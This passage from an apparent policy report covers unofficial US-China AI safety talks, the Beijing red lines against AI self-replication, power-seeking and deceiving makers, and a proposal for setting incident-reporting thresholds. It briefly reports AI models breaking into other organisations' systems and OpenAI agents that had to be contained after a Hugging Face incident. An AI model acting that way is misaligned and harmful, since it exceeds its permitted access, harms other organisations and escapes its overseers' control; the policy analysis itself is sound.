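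### What unofficial talks have produced

Experts can discuss proposals that their governments are not ready to endorse. The most specific result of such talks so far came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao agreed on red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers.

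The list shows that leading scientists in both countries can agree on which behaviour is dangerous. But it does not bind any company or government, and by September 2026 four American companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

Other talks have covered broader subjects. The National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026) published a consensus document from a dialogue on the digital economy. Part of it describes how the two governments approach technology. China issues broad plans, such as its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, while the United States has no formal plan for the digital economy as a whole. Agreeing on a description is a modest achievement, but it can prevent negotiators from misreading each other's policies.

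It is hard to tell whether such meetings influence governments. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons came eight months after the scientists' meeting in Beijing, but officials had also held talks in Geneva in between. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, argues that the Hugging Face incident has made regular contact more important, and notes that an open-source Chinese model helped contain OpenAI's agents. It also warns that strategic competition could overshadow the official dialogue unless both governments align their policies with their stated aims.

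Unofficial groups could help officials set the reporting threshold for the incident channel, which the September agreement left out. They could take ten real incidents from 2026, ask American and Chinese engineers separately which ones each government should have reported to the other, and publish the cases on which the engineers disagreed.
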